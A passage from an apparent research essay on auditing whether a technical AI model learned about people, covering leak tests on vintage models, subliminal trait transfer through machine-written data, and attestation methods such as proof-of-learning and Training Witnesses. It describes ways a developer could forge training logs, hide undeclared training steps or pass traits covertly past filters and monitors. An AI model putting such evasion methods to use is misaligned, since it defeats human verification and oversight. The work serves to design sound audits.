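| talkie, fine-tuned | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 fine-tuning examples | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% | 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 fine-tuning examples | 1913 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% | 1,168 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1,350 |

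TimeCapsuleLLM, a much smaller model trained on London texts, has the cleanest record. But it also failed the strict standard on every event before its cutoff, so this record is not useful evidence. Luo and colleagues mention that this line of models still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Luo and colleagues had the training corpus, so they could look for the causes of particular leaks. One leak was the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, five years after TypewriterLM's cutoff. It probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. Another, in an early version of the model, concerned the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and probably came from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. Both publications are serials, and the filter relied on the main date in each source's library record. For a serial, that can be the year the series began, which was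 1882 for *Mineral Resources* and 1789 for the *Journal*. Later volumes of any series that started before 1913 could therefore pass the filter. The researchers have not yet found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

One faulty assumption about a catalogue field let in a whole class of documents. An auditor who measured the average error rate on planted passages would miss this, unless some of those passages happened to be in late volumes of old serials. The minerals volume is also the kind of source that someone building a technical corpus would include, and someone filtering for politics would not think to check it for the founding of Czechoslovakia.

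Talkie's leaks are harder to trace from outside. In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted at its release that anyone could download the weights, and hoped the developers would later release the training data too. Without the data, outsiders can discover that talkie can produce information about Roosevelt, but they cannot search for the document that information came from.

### A score of zero from a model with known leaks

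Talkie did not meet the strict standard on any of the 1,025 later events, although its developers had already found that it contained some knowledge of events after 1930. An inspector who relied only on the test might have certified it as free of such knowledge.

By the 3/*n* rule, no hits in 1,025 questions allows a true hit rate of up to 0.29%. This bound applies only to events like those in the test, which were prominent enough to appear in a Wikipedia timeline and for Gemini to recognise. Even for those events, a second run could give a different result. Luo and colleagues report that in an earlier run, talkie answered a question about the New Deal in the same format and correctly dated its start to 1933.

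The upper limit on the share of events that leaked also needs a correction for leaked events the test misses. Talkie met the strict standard on only 34.5% of events from before its cutoff, though its corpus must have covered many of the others. If the test detects leaked events at the same rate, the limit rises from 0.29% to about 0.85%, or nearly nine of the 1,025 events. Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than events the developers meant to include, so the real detection rate may well be lower and the limit higher.

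The relaxed standard did produce hits, on 0.9% of the later events, or about nine. Some may be lucky guesses, since a model trained on many texts about the 1920s can produce true statements about the 1930s. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth was above 2% in a given quarter. Some models whose training data could not have included most of the outcomes scored 0.64, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. General assumptions about dates and eras helped them. The researchers recommend comparing a suspect model with one that cannot contain the knowledge, on the same questions. Using this method to test whether a model can model humans would require a comparison model that certainly contains no knowledge of people, which nobody has.

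Both vintage teams also measured how improbable their models rated descriptions of historical events. Talkie rated events after its cutoff as less probable, most clearly those of the 1950s and 1960s. TypewriterLM showed a similar pattern, but a modern model did not. This is good evidence that most later history is missing from Talkie and TypewriterLM. But the result is an average over many events, and Luo and colleagues say it cannot rule out leaks.

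They also warn that their test may miss leaked social values. An inspector can ask when Czechoslovakia was founded and check the answer in an encyclopedia. To detect attitudes from after 1913, the inspector has to think of a question that would reveal them and then judge whether the answer fits the period. The ability to model people is probably hard to test for in the same way. A model that has learned to write what its judge likes may never state a fact about the judge, so a list of factual questions would miss what it had learned.

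### Why a date is an easier boundary

Both teams wanted a clean corpus and published the leaks they found. An inspector could not count on a dishonest developer to do either. The teams also had a much clearer rule to apply, since people who disagree about whether a volume dates from before 1914 can usually settle the matter by checking its title page. The serials slipped through because the filter used the wrong date, even though the right one existed.

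Auditors would have no clear test for whether to exclude a report on why pilots overlook a warning light. An engineer would need its information about the light, while an inspector would want it removed because of its information about the pilots. Two honest auditors could disagree about thousands of such documents, and neither could then say what share of the forbidden material the filter had caught. A written rule can make their decisions consistent, but one that excluded any document reporting measurements of human behaviour would also exclude much of medicine.

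Even a perfect filter would also achieve less here than it would for a date cutoff. A model trained only on text from before 1931 can't learn from it who won the 1936 election, although it could make a good guess. But technical text with every explicit mention of people removed may still contain enough scattered hints for a model to infer a fair amount about the people who wrote it.

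## How knowledge of people can arrive through technical data

A model trained on a technical corpus could learn about people even if an auditor read every document and found no mention of a person. It could learn from traces that human behaviour leaves in measurements, or from another AI model that wrote part of the data. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of learning, but with cities, numbers and favourite animals rather than human psychology.

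### Piecing a fact together from hints

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a fact missing from its training data from hints scattered across many documents. They chose five large cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one, for example 16,900 km to Sydney. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the labelled city, so that the model couldn't identify it from a close neighbour.

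When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred to choose between a typical food from the hidden city's country and foods from neighbouring countries, putting 57% probability on the right one. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models wrote out no reasoning, so a monitor reading their output could not have seen them make the inference.

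Other tasks used coin flips and arithmetic. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of a function could often write its definition if it was simple, such as *x* + 14, but struggled with more complex ones. The models also did worse when nothing in the data named the hidden quantity. In one such task, each example came from one of two functions, and the models identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety.

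Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found almost no ability of this kind. They trained open models on facts about invented people, such as one person's birth year and that a second person was born the same year. When asked for the second person's birth year, their main model was right 5% of the time, the same as random guessing among 20 years. It was right every time when both facts were in the prompt.

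The two results are probably compatible. Working out where City 50337 is improves a model's predictions on thousands of training examples, whereas combining two facts about birth years improves its predictions on none. If this explanation is right, a model trained on a technical corpus is most likely to infer whatever helps it predict a large part of that corpus.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later experiments in which models could describe behaviour they had picked up in training, and work in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. Judging a source's reliability is a step towards modelling its author, although in at least one of these experiments the "source" was only an artificial tag. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Current models are far more capable than either, so the failures seen in 2024 are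 a poor guide to what a new model would miss.

### Human behaviour as the hidden quantity

In engineering data, the equivalent of City 50337 might be an operator's alertness. A control-room log records when each alarm sounded and when someone responded. If responses slow down towards the end of a night shift, a model trained to predict the log would do better if it represented the operator's alertness, even if the developer had removed every name and word about people. In economic data, hourly electricity demand reflects when people sleep and cook, and prices that cluster just below round numbers reflect how shoppers read them.

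This is conjecture, because no published study has trained a large technical model on such data and checked what it learned about people. The small networks that learned to predict people's choices in bandit tasks did so from records of behaviour alone, but those records contained little else. A real corpus would mix the signal with a great deal of irrelevant material.

The comparison with Paris is also imperfect because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining and only had to match a pattern to it, whereas a technical model would have no stored knowledge of people to match. It might learn that responses slow down at night and so predict when an operator was likely to miss an alarm. An inspector who asked it about fatigue would still find nothing, because the model could not answer.

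A developer could leave out the control-room logs. Electricity demand would be harder to give up in a model meant to design power grids.

### Traits that pass through machine-written data

Developers increasingly train models on data that other models have written, such as worked solutions and code. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can acquire a trait from such data even when the data has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps:

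1. Researchers instruct a chat model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

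In the original experiment, this training raised the share of answers naming owls by 48 percentage points, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Their own version gave the teacher much less freedom, letting it only reword sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The effect was 11 points for eagles, only two or three for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

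The transfer occurred even when the text was hostile to dolphins. After the teacher paraphrased sentences that called dolphins "vicious bullies", its students' preference for dolphins was still 18 points higher. Gisler and colleagues tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student. They also had no human validation of the paraphrases, so slight shifts in meaning may explain part of the effect.

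Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that mathematics solutions, chemical symbols and Python code, all of which belong in a technical corpus, can also pass a teacher model's preference to a student. In 678 of 900 cases, training raised the probability of some other trait by a larger factor than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those at least one of these traits was closely related to the teacher's. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could boost "green" more than "emerald" in the student. An inspector who knew the teacher's exact preference and tested the student only for that could therefore miss the main effect.

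### One explanation and a dispute

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how a model can acquire a love of cats from training on numbers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift changes what the model writes about animals and, very slightly, which numbers it picks when it continues a list. A student model trained to pick the same numbers learns the same shift, so its answers about animals change too.

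To test this, the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while leaving the instruction in place, and nearly all of the transfer disappeared. When they removed the instruction and added the shift directly, students acquired the preference. If this account is right, reading the data more carefully will not help an auditor, because the numbers reflect only small differences in how one particular model picks numbers and contain no message about cats.

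Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a by-product of one training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" limits how complex the change can be. They found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. If this holds, it would be good news for inspectors, since developers normally train all the weights in pretraining. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student model trained with its standard opening instruction named wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it.

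However, Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned it separately for each rank and found that the lowest ranks transferred most. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for one with all its weights trained. Training all the weights on 500,000 distinct sequences also transferred the preference strongly, but repeating a small set many times did not have the same effect.

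In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with only 160 million parameters. The claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA is therefore wrong. The finding about wording still stands, because Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same opening instruction they had used in training.

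A failed transfer is also weak evidence that the data cannot carry a trait. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, preferences for frogs and rabbits did not pass to the student model. Feng and colleagues transferred both in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, by changing the training settings. They conclude that an audit of synthetic data should take into account how the developer will use it.

### Transfer between different models

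A technical model would probably not share its starting weights with the chatbot that wrote its exercises. This matters because most of the strong results come from teachers and students built on the same model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found no transfer of a counting skill from a Qwen model to one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. When Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, it named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student trained on the same sequences.

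Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the student models that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and measured the gain among those models.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
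| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models therefore happens but is usually weak, at least through numbers. Exceptions included a gain of 61 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

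The gap between same-model and different-model pairs was much less consistent when Tang and colleagues used a richer training signal, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This was partly because the teacher gave "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentioned bears. In one pairing of different models, excluding animal names from the calculation removed almost all of the transfer.

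Ordinary prose also carries a teacher model's traits between model families more easily than numbers do, probably because it contains faint clues that any model can pick up. Feng and colleagues examined a dataset written by a Catholicism-loving teacher model and filtered to remove references to Catholicism. About one entry in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". In a technical corpus, the equivalent might be a chatbot's worked solution that warns of "a common mistake" in the third step. A model can learn something about how students think from that warning, though a careful filter could at least catch it.

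### A preference is not an ability

Every student model in the animal experiments already knew what an owl or a dolphin was. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind can't distinguish whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept the teacher favours. Either way, the student gains no new skill, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a model with no understanding of people could acquire it.

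Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. Student models trained on the remaining answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Students did not improve when the teacher had not been trained to count letters.

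The students could already count letters, though badly, so the researchers also tested a skill that no model could have learned before. They trained a teacher to imitate a small neural network with random weights, which turns four numbers into four others. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers then explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities. A student that learned from the text alone learned the answer format but not the function. For both skills, the steering-vector account seems incomplete, because no single vector that the researchers could find reproduced the skill as well on unfamiliar inputs.

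Nobody has tested whether the ability to model people can transfer this way. It is a much broader skill than counting letters, and in every experiment by Dubiński and colleagues the student performed worse than its teacher. An inspector should worry most about a developer who fine-tunes a copy of a technical model on text about people, then has the copy write equations and code to train the original. The two models would share starting weights, the condition that most favours transfer, and an audit of the original's training corpus would find only equations and code.

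### What an auditor should ask about machine-written data

For each machine-written document, the auditor needs to know which model wrote or edited it, and what knowledge that model contained. Even light editing counts, because the teacher model in the paraphrase experiment only reworded sentences. The European Union's disclosure template would probably miss such editing.

Gisler and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour of the model that wrote the data and tracking where data came from. Testing behaviour is a sensible start, but it may not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that stated a preference either at the beginning or at the end. The teachers were about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on substantially less of it. To know what a teacher might transmit, an auditor would also have to examine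 the teacher's own training data, and then the training data of any model that wrote part of it.

The auditor should also ask whether the teacher model shares starting weights with the student under inspection, and whether the student learned from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. A developer who used probabilities could hand over every document and still leave out the teacher's main influence. The same is true of a developer who used ratings from an AI judge, like those used to train talkie.

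The safest rule would be to accept machine-written data only from ordinary programs, such as simulators and proof checkers, or from models that had passed the same inspection. The developer would then lose the help of the best general models. The rule would also be hard to apply to code and papers from the web, because people rarely disclose which model helped write them. For those, the developer could use only text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that would exclude four years of science and engineering.

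## Proving which data produced the weights

A developer could show the verifier (the party that checks the developer's claims) a dataset containing only physics and engineering, then train the model on something else. To rule that out, the verifier needs training-data attestation, which is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a given set of weights came from a declared dataset and procedure. The developer has to collect most of this evidence during training, because the verifier can learn little from the finished weights about how they were produced.

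### Why the weights alone cannot settle it

In membership inference, a tester gives the model a document and predicts from the model's response whether that document was in the training set. Models usually predict text they were trained on more accurately than similar text they weren't, so an unusually low error suggests that the model was trained on the document. The two unsuccessful scores that Arunkumar and colleagues tried on Federal Reserve documents were tests of this kind.

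The verifier wants to know whether the training set contained any text about people that the developer left off the list. Even a perfect membership test would not be enough to establish this, because the tester has to start with a particular document and check whether it was in the training set.

A negative result from a membership test can also mislead. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, studied "unlearning", altering a trained model to remove the effect of particular data. They show that a document isn't necessarily forgotten when membership tests fail to detect it, though auditors often assume it is. The tests learn to separate documents the model trained on from documents it never saw. An unlearned document belongs to neither group, because the model still represents it differently from unseen text. Auditors who rely on these tests therefore overestimate how much a model has forgotten.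 The finding doesn't apply to a model that never trained on the material, but a developer could train on everything, suppress what the model learned about people, and present the result as a model that never learned it.

Developers can also dispute a positive result. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, constructed training logs showing how almost the same model could have come from a dataset without the disputed item. They did this for at least 98.8% of the images in a standard collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% in a collection of small photographs. The method failed for outliers, items unlike the rest of the data. This may help a verifier, since a short story would be an outlier in a corpus of equations, but the paper proves this failure only for simple linear models.

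These logs rely on forgeability, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) defined in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. At each step of training, the algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Two batches with no examples in common can have nearly the same average change. One dataset "forges" another if, for every step of a real training run on the second, the first contains a batch that would have produced almost the same weights.

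The proof that such datasets exist uses the fact that averages vary less as batches grow. If the change that one example produces has variance σ², summed over all the weights, then the average over a batch of *b* examples has variance σ²/*b*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average falls more than ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(*b*ε²), which shrinks towards zero as *b* grows. Two batches within ε of the expected value are within 2ε of each other, so either could replace the other. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues replaced batches containing a chosen image with batches that lacked it, and the resulting weights differed by as little as about one part in a million. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of the weights during training can prove that a piece of data was absent. A verifier therefore has to check the training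 process itself.

The proof assumes that both datasets are random draws from the same source, which makes it less damaging for a technical model than it sounds. Romantic novels and papers on fluid dynamics would probably push the weights in different directions on average, and larger batches would make the difference clearer because each kind of batch would settle around its own average. None of these studies tested whether technical text can be used to forge the updates that text about people would produce in a large model.

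### Replaying part of the run

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to show who had trained a model. During training, the developer logs the training settings, copies of the weights at intervals (checkpoints) and the batches used between them. A verifier picks a segment, loads its first checkpoint, trains on the logged batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

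The logs were meant to expose thieves, who have only the finished weights and would have to invent the entire training history. A developer who wants to hide some of its data has a real history and needs to alter only the steps that used that data.

When a verifier replays the training, the resulting weights rarely match the logged ones exactly. Computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and on graphics chips that order can vary between runs. So the verifier has to allow a small error, and a forger can try to stay within it.

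Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much error an honest replay produces. They repeated training steps on four networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, and then tried the published forging methods on the same runs. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a third, less precise format. A verifier who measured the honest error first would easily catch such forgeries. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was harder to catch, and in the least precise format the forger's error was sometimes no larger than the honest error.

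The tolerance is also hard to set. With random choices in the software switched off, replaying a run on the same chip model gave no error. Replaying it on a different chip gave an error of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times what an honest run usually shows on one chip. So a verifier who set the tolerance on its own hardware could reject an honest developer who used another kind. The safest solution is for the verifier to use the developer's type of hardware and demand an exact match.

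### Fixing the order of the data in advance

A replay shows that the logged data could have produced the logged weights, but it doesn't rule out that the developer could have written a second, equally consistent log. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They define proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced the weights. The protocol must withstand any cheat with a feasible amount of computing power, whereas proof-of-learning guards only against cheats who use less computing power than the original training run.

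Their main defence uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Changing a single character of the data changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one. The developer hashes every document, joins the results to a random number *r*, and hashes everything again to get a seed:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

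Here *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the documents. If the developer later swaps one document in the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the new starting weights and order don't match the checkpoints. The developer also can't craft a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know in advance what the weights will be when training reaches that document.

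The verifier then has to check that training followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to the data they have just trained on. They score how well a model has memorized a document by subtracting its error on that document from its average error on documents held out of training. The average score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the documents, then declines. They saw this in GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and in models with up to 1 billion weights. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. A verifier can sample 1% of the documents in each segment and check that the scores peak where they should according to the log. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the computation of the original run.

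The tests exposed invented checkpoints, logs that spliced two runs together, and runs that skipped declared data. They can't expose undeclared extra data because the verifier has no documents to score. Such data is the main worry with a technical model. Retraining the affected segment does reveal it. In one experiment, the researchers added GitHub code amounting to 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The weights changed by a suspiciously large amount in that segment, and retraining confirmed that the declared data could not have produced the change. But Choi and colleagues admit that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

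The seed also has to come from data that exist before training starts, so the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This excludes training with verifiable rewards, an obvious way to improve a model that works on mathematics and code.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could replace spot checks with a mathematical guarantee that covers every step. The developer first publishes commitments, short strings that lock in the dataset and the weights without revealing them. It then expresses the training computation as an enormous set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a developer who altered a step can't feasibly produce a passing proof. Since the verifier never sees the data, the method would also address the concerns of companies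 such as xAI that treat their sources as trade secrets.

Producing the proofs takes far too long. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small addition to the weights, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. AI chips are fast because they use approximate arithmetic on short numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic, often on numbers 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one step of a 7-billion-weight model, these values and the rest of the work take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the prover has to handle the layers one at a time to fit the work on one chip.

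*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. The final proof for a whole run is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second. However, Xia and colleagues list the model's size as unreported, and this method, too, covers only fine-tuning with a small addition.

Proving a full training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says this takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months. Liang and colleagues therefore prove test results instead of training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses test questions, and the developer proves what the committed model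 scored. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. An inspector could use this method to check that test results came from the right weights, but the proof contains no information about the training data.

If they cost less, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm facts about a dataset's contents as well as its identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer proves that committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, and auditors can then request the result of any calculation on that data. An auditor could ask how many documents a particular classifier labels as being about people and get a provably correct count without reading the documents, though the count would still include the classifier's mistakes.

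Secure hardware is a faster alternative. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying that program. Xia and colleagues point out that the verifier must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and two rival governments might not agree on which manufacturer to trust.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that records every step but replays only a random few. It appeared in September 2026. A recording program runs alongside the training code on the developer's own machines, and handles each step as follows:

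1. The recorder stores fingerprints of the current weights, the batch of data, and the optimizer state (values, such as running averages, that the training algorithm carries over from earlier steps).
2. The training code carries out the step, and the recorder adds fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The recorder calculates a random number from the record so far. This number determines whether to replay the step, with a 1% chance in the main tests.
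4. If the step is chosen, the recorder repeats it with the declared training code and compares the results.
5. The recorder signs the entry, together with a hash of the previous entry, using a key that it never uses again.

Because each entry contains a hash of the one before, nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the rest of the chain. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so a developer can't secretly train the model between steps. The developer also has to commit to the result of a step before finding out whether the recorder will replay it.

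Storing or fully hashing billions of weights at every step would slow training badly, so Liu and Sharma use a "sketch". They multiply each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower matrix of random numbers, which turns each row of weights into a short list of numbers. If a row has 1,000 weights and its sketch has 10 numbers, a change that leaves the sketch intact has to satisfy 10 equations at once. Because the coefficients are random, a cheat would have to alter at least 11 weights in that row to do this. Anyone who receives a copy of the model can calculate its sketch and look for a match in the record.

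The recorder fingerprints the data by hashing every run of text of a chosen minimum length, so a verifier can hash a passage and search for it in the record. The verifier can use this search to check a developer's claim that it used the passage (an inclusion query) or left it out (an exclusion query). Liu and Sharma say that the system protects against false claims of both kinds when the verifier has the training data as well as the model. If the verifier has only the final weights, the system protects only against undeclared data.

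Exclusion queries can show only that exact passages were absent from a model's training data. A verifier could confirm that *Pride and Prejudice* was absent but miss a paraphrase of it, which would have different hashes. No query can cover all text about people, so the auditor still has to examine the corpus to check that the model never saw any.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. By replaying 1% of training steps, it detected almost every run in which they had substituted, added or removed enough text to poison a model, according to earlier research. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests could not reliably detect additions. The amount of text that can poison a model may differ from the amount that would teach it about people, so these results don't directly give a detection rate for a technical model.

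The sketch is public, so Liu and Sharma also tried to train a 100-million-weight model to change its behaviour without changing the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt they report. In another test, they gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this test as minimal and did not commission a professional security audit.

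Recording adds little enough time and memory use to be practical. In the run with 2 billion weights, split across two graphics chips, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The chips spent much of their time waiting for data from each other, and the recorder did some of its work during those waits. No test has shown whether the overhead stays this low for models hundreds of times larger.

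### Who has to trust what

The greatest weakness of Training Witnesses is that its recorder runs on machines the developer controls. The fast version relies on deliberately scrambled software, which is meant to prevent the developer from forging, copying or modifying it. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and don't claim that the protection is exhaustively secure. It may be good enough for their first use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government with skilled engineers and a strong motive would be much harder to defend against. Their design also allows for a recorder that proves cryptographically that it ran correctly, but they built the scrambled version for speed. Inspectors could instead re-run part of the training on hardware they control.

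The system also doesn't verify how the starting weights were produced. The verifier receives a copy of them, but a developer could start from a model that had already learned about people and then record a training run that used only technical data. Choi and colleagues' seed would prevent this for a model trained from scratch, because anyone can use it to calculate what the starting weights should have been. A verifier would be wise to require both methods. A developer who started from an existing model would also need a record of how that model was trained.

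A developer could try to avoid detection by restarting the run until none of the replayed steps was undeclared. Liu and Sharma's rules prevent this by giving each run a single-use number and treating an abandoned run as a failure. That would penalize honest developers, because hardware faults often interrupt large runs. An agreement would need to let them resume without getting a new random selection of steps to replay.

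### How many undeclared steps would escape

If the recorder replays each step independently with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes an undeclared step, the chance of catching at least one of *k* undeclared steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table uses the batches of 491,520 tokens from Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run and counts a book as 100,000 words.

| Undeclared steps | Text they could hold | Chance of detection, replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 10% of steps |
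|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 37 books | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | about 180 books | 39% | 99.5% |
| 300 | about 1,100 books | 95% | over 99.9% |

If a verifier replays 1% of the run, a developer could train on 37 undeclared books over 10 steps and go undetected about nine times out of ten. Catching at least one of those steps with 95% probability would require replaying about 26% of the run. Larger models usually train with larger batches, so each undeclared step could hold more text.

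Liu and Sharma's bounds support this calculation for the usual kind of cheating. Training on undeclared text with a standard optimizer normally changes the optimizer state, and a replay checks that state in full. If the recorder replays 1% of steps, their bound on the chance that such a step goes undetected is 0.99, as in the table.

Their general theorem guarantees much less, because it also covers a developer who changes only the weights, in a way the sketch can't detect. In that case, a replay compares only one randomly chosen weight. If the hidden change affected 100 weights out of 2 billion, a replay would have a one in 20 million chance of exposing it, and the guaranteed chance of catching a developer who took 300 such steps would be about one in 7 million. This is a worst case, and such a small change would be unlikely to teach a model much about people. Their failed attempts to train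 around the sketch suggest that larger changes are hard to hide, but that evidence comes from one small model.

### What a perfect record would leave open

Attestation can't show that the declared data teach a model nothing about people. A flawless record of TypewriterLM's training would list the minerals volume but not the fact about Czechoslovakia that the model probably learned from it. Similarly, a record could confirm that a student model was trained only on numbers from an owl-loving chatbot, or list every rating from an AI judge, without showing what the model learned from the numbers or ratings.

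A developer also cannot attest a model it has already trained without a record. Choi and colleagues' method needs the seed before training begins, and Training Witnesses has to observe each step as it happens. An agreement would have to exempt older models, rely on other evidence for them, or require developers to retrain them.

A record also covers only the weights that the recorded run produced. After an honest, fully recorded run, the developer could copy the model to another data centre and train the copy on novels and chat logs. The original would still match its record, which wouldn't reveal the copy. A verifier can compare the sketch of any model it receives with the record and reject one that doesn't match. But it can't inspect a copy it doesn't know about, and an ability removed by data filtering may return after very few steps of further training.

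## Testing behaviour

Even a complete training record doesn't show what a model learned from its data, so an inspector will also want to test the model. Psychologists have developed theory-of-mind tests for children since the 1980s, and AI researchers have adapted many of them for language models.

### A false-belief test, step by step

The best-known test is the false-belief task, which checks whether someone can work out that another person believes something untrue. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, used this version:

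1. Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, makes a note to buy tacos there later, and drives on until she can't see it.
2. Bob, the owner, then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, where it stays.
3. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck.

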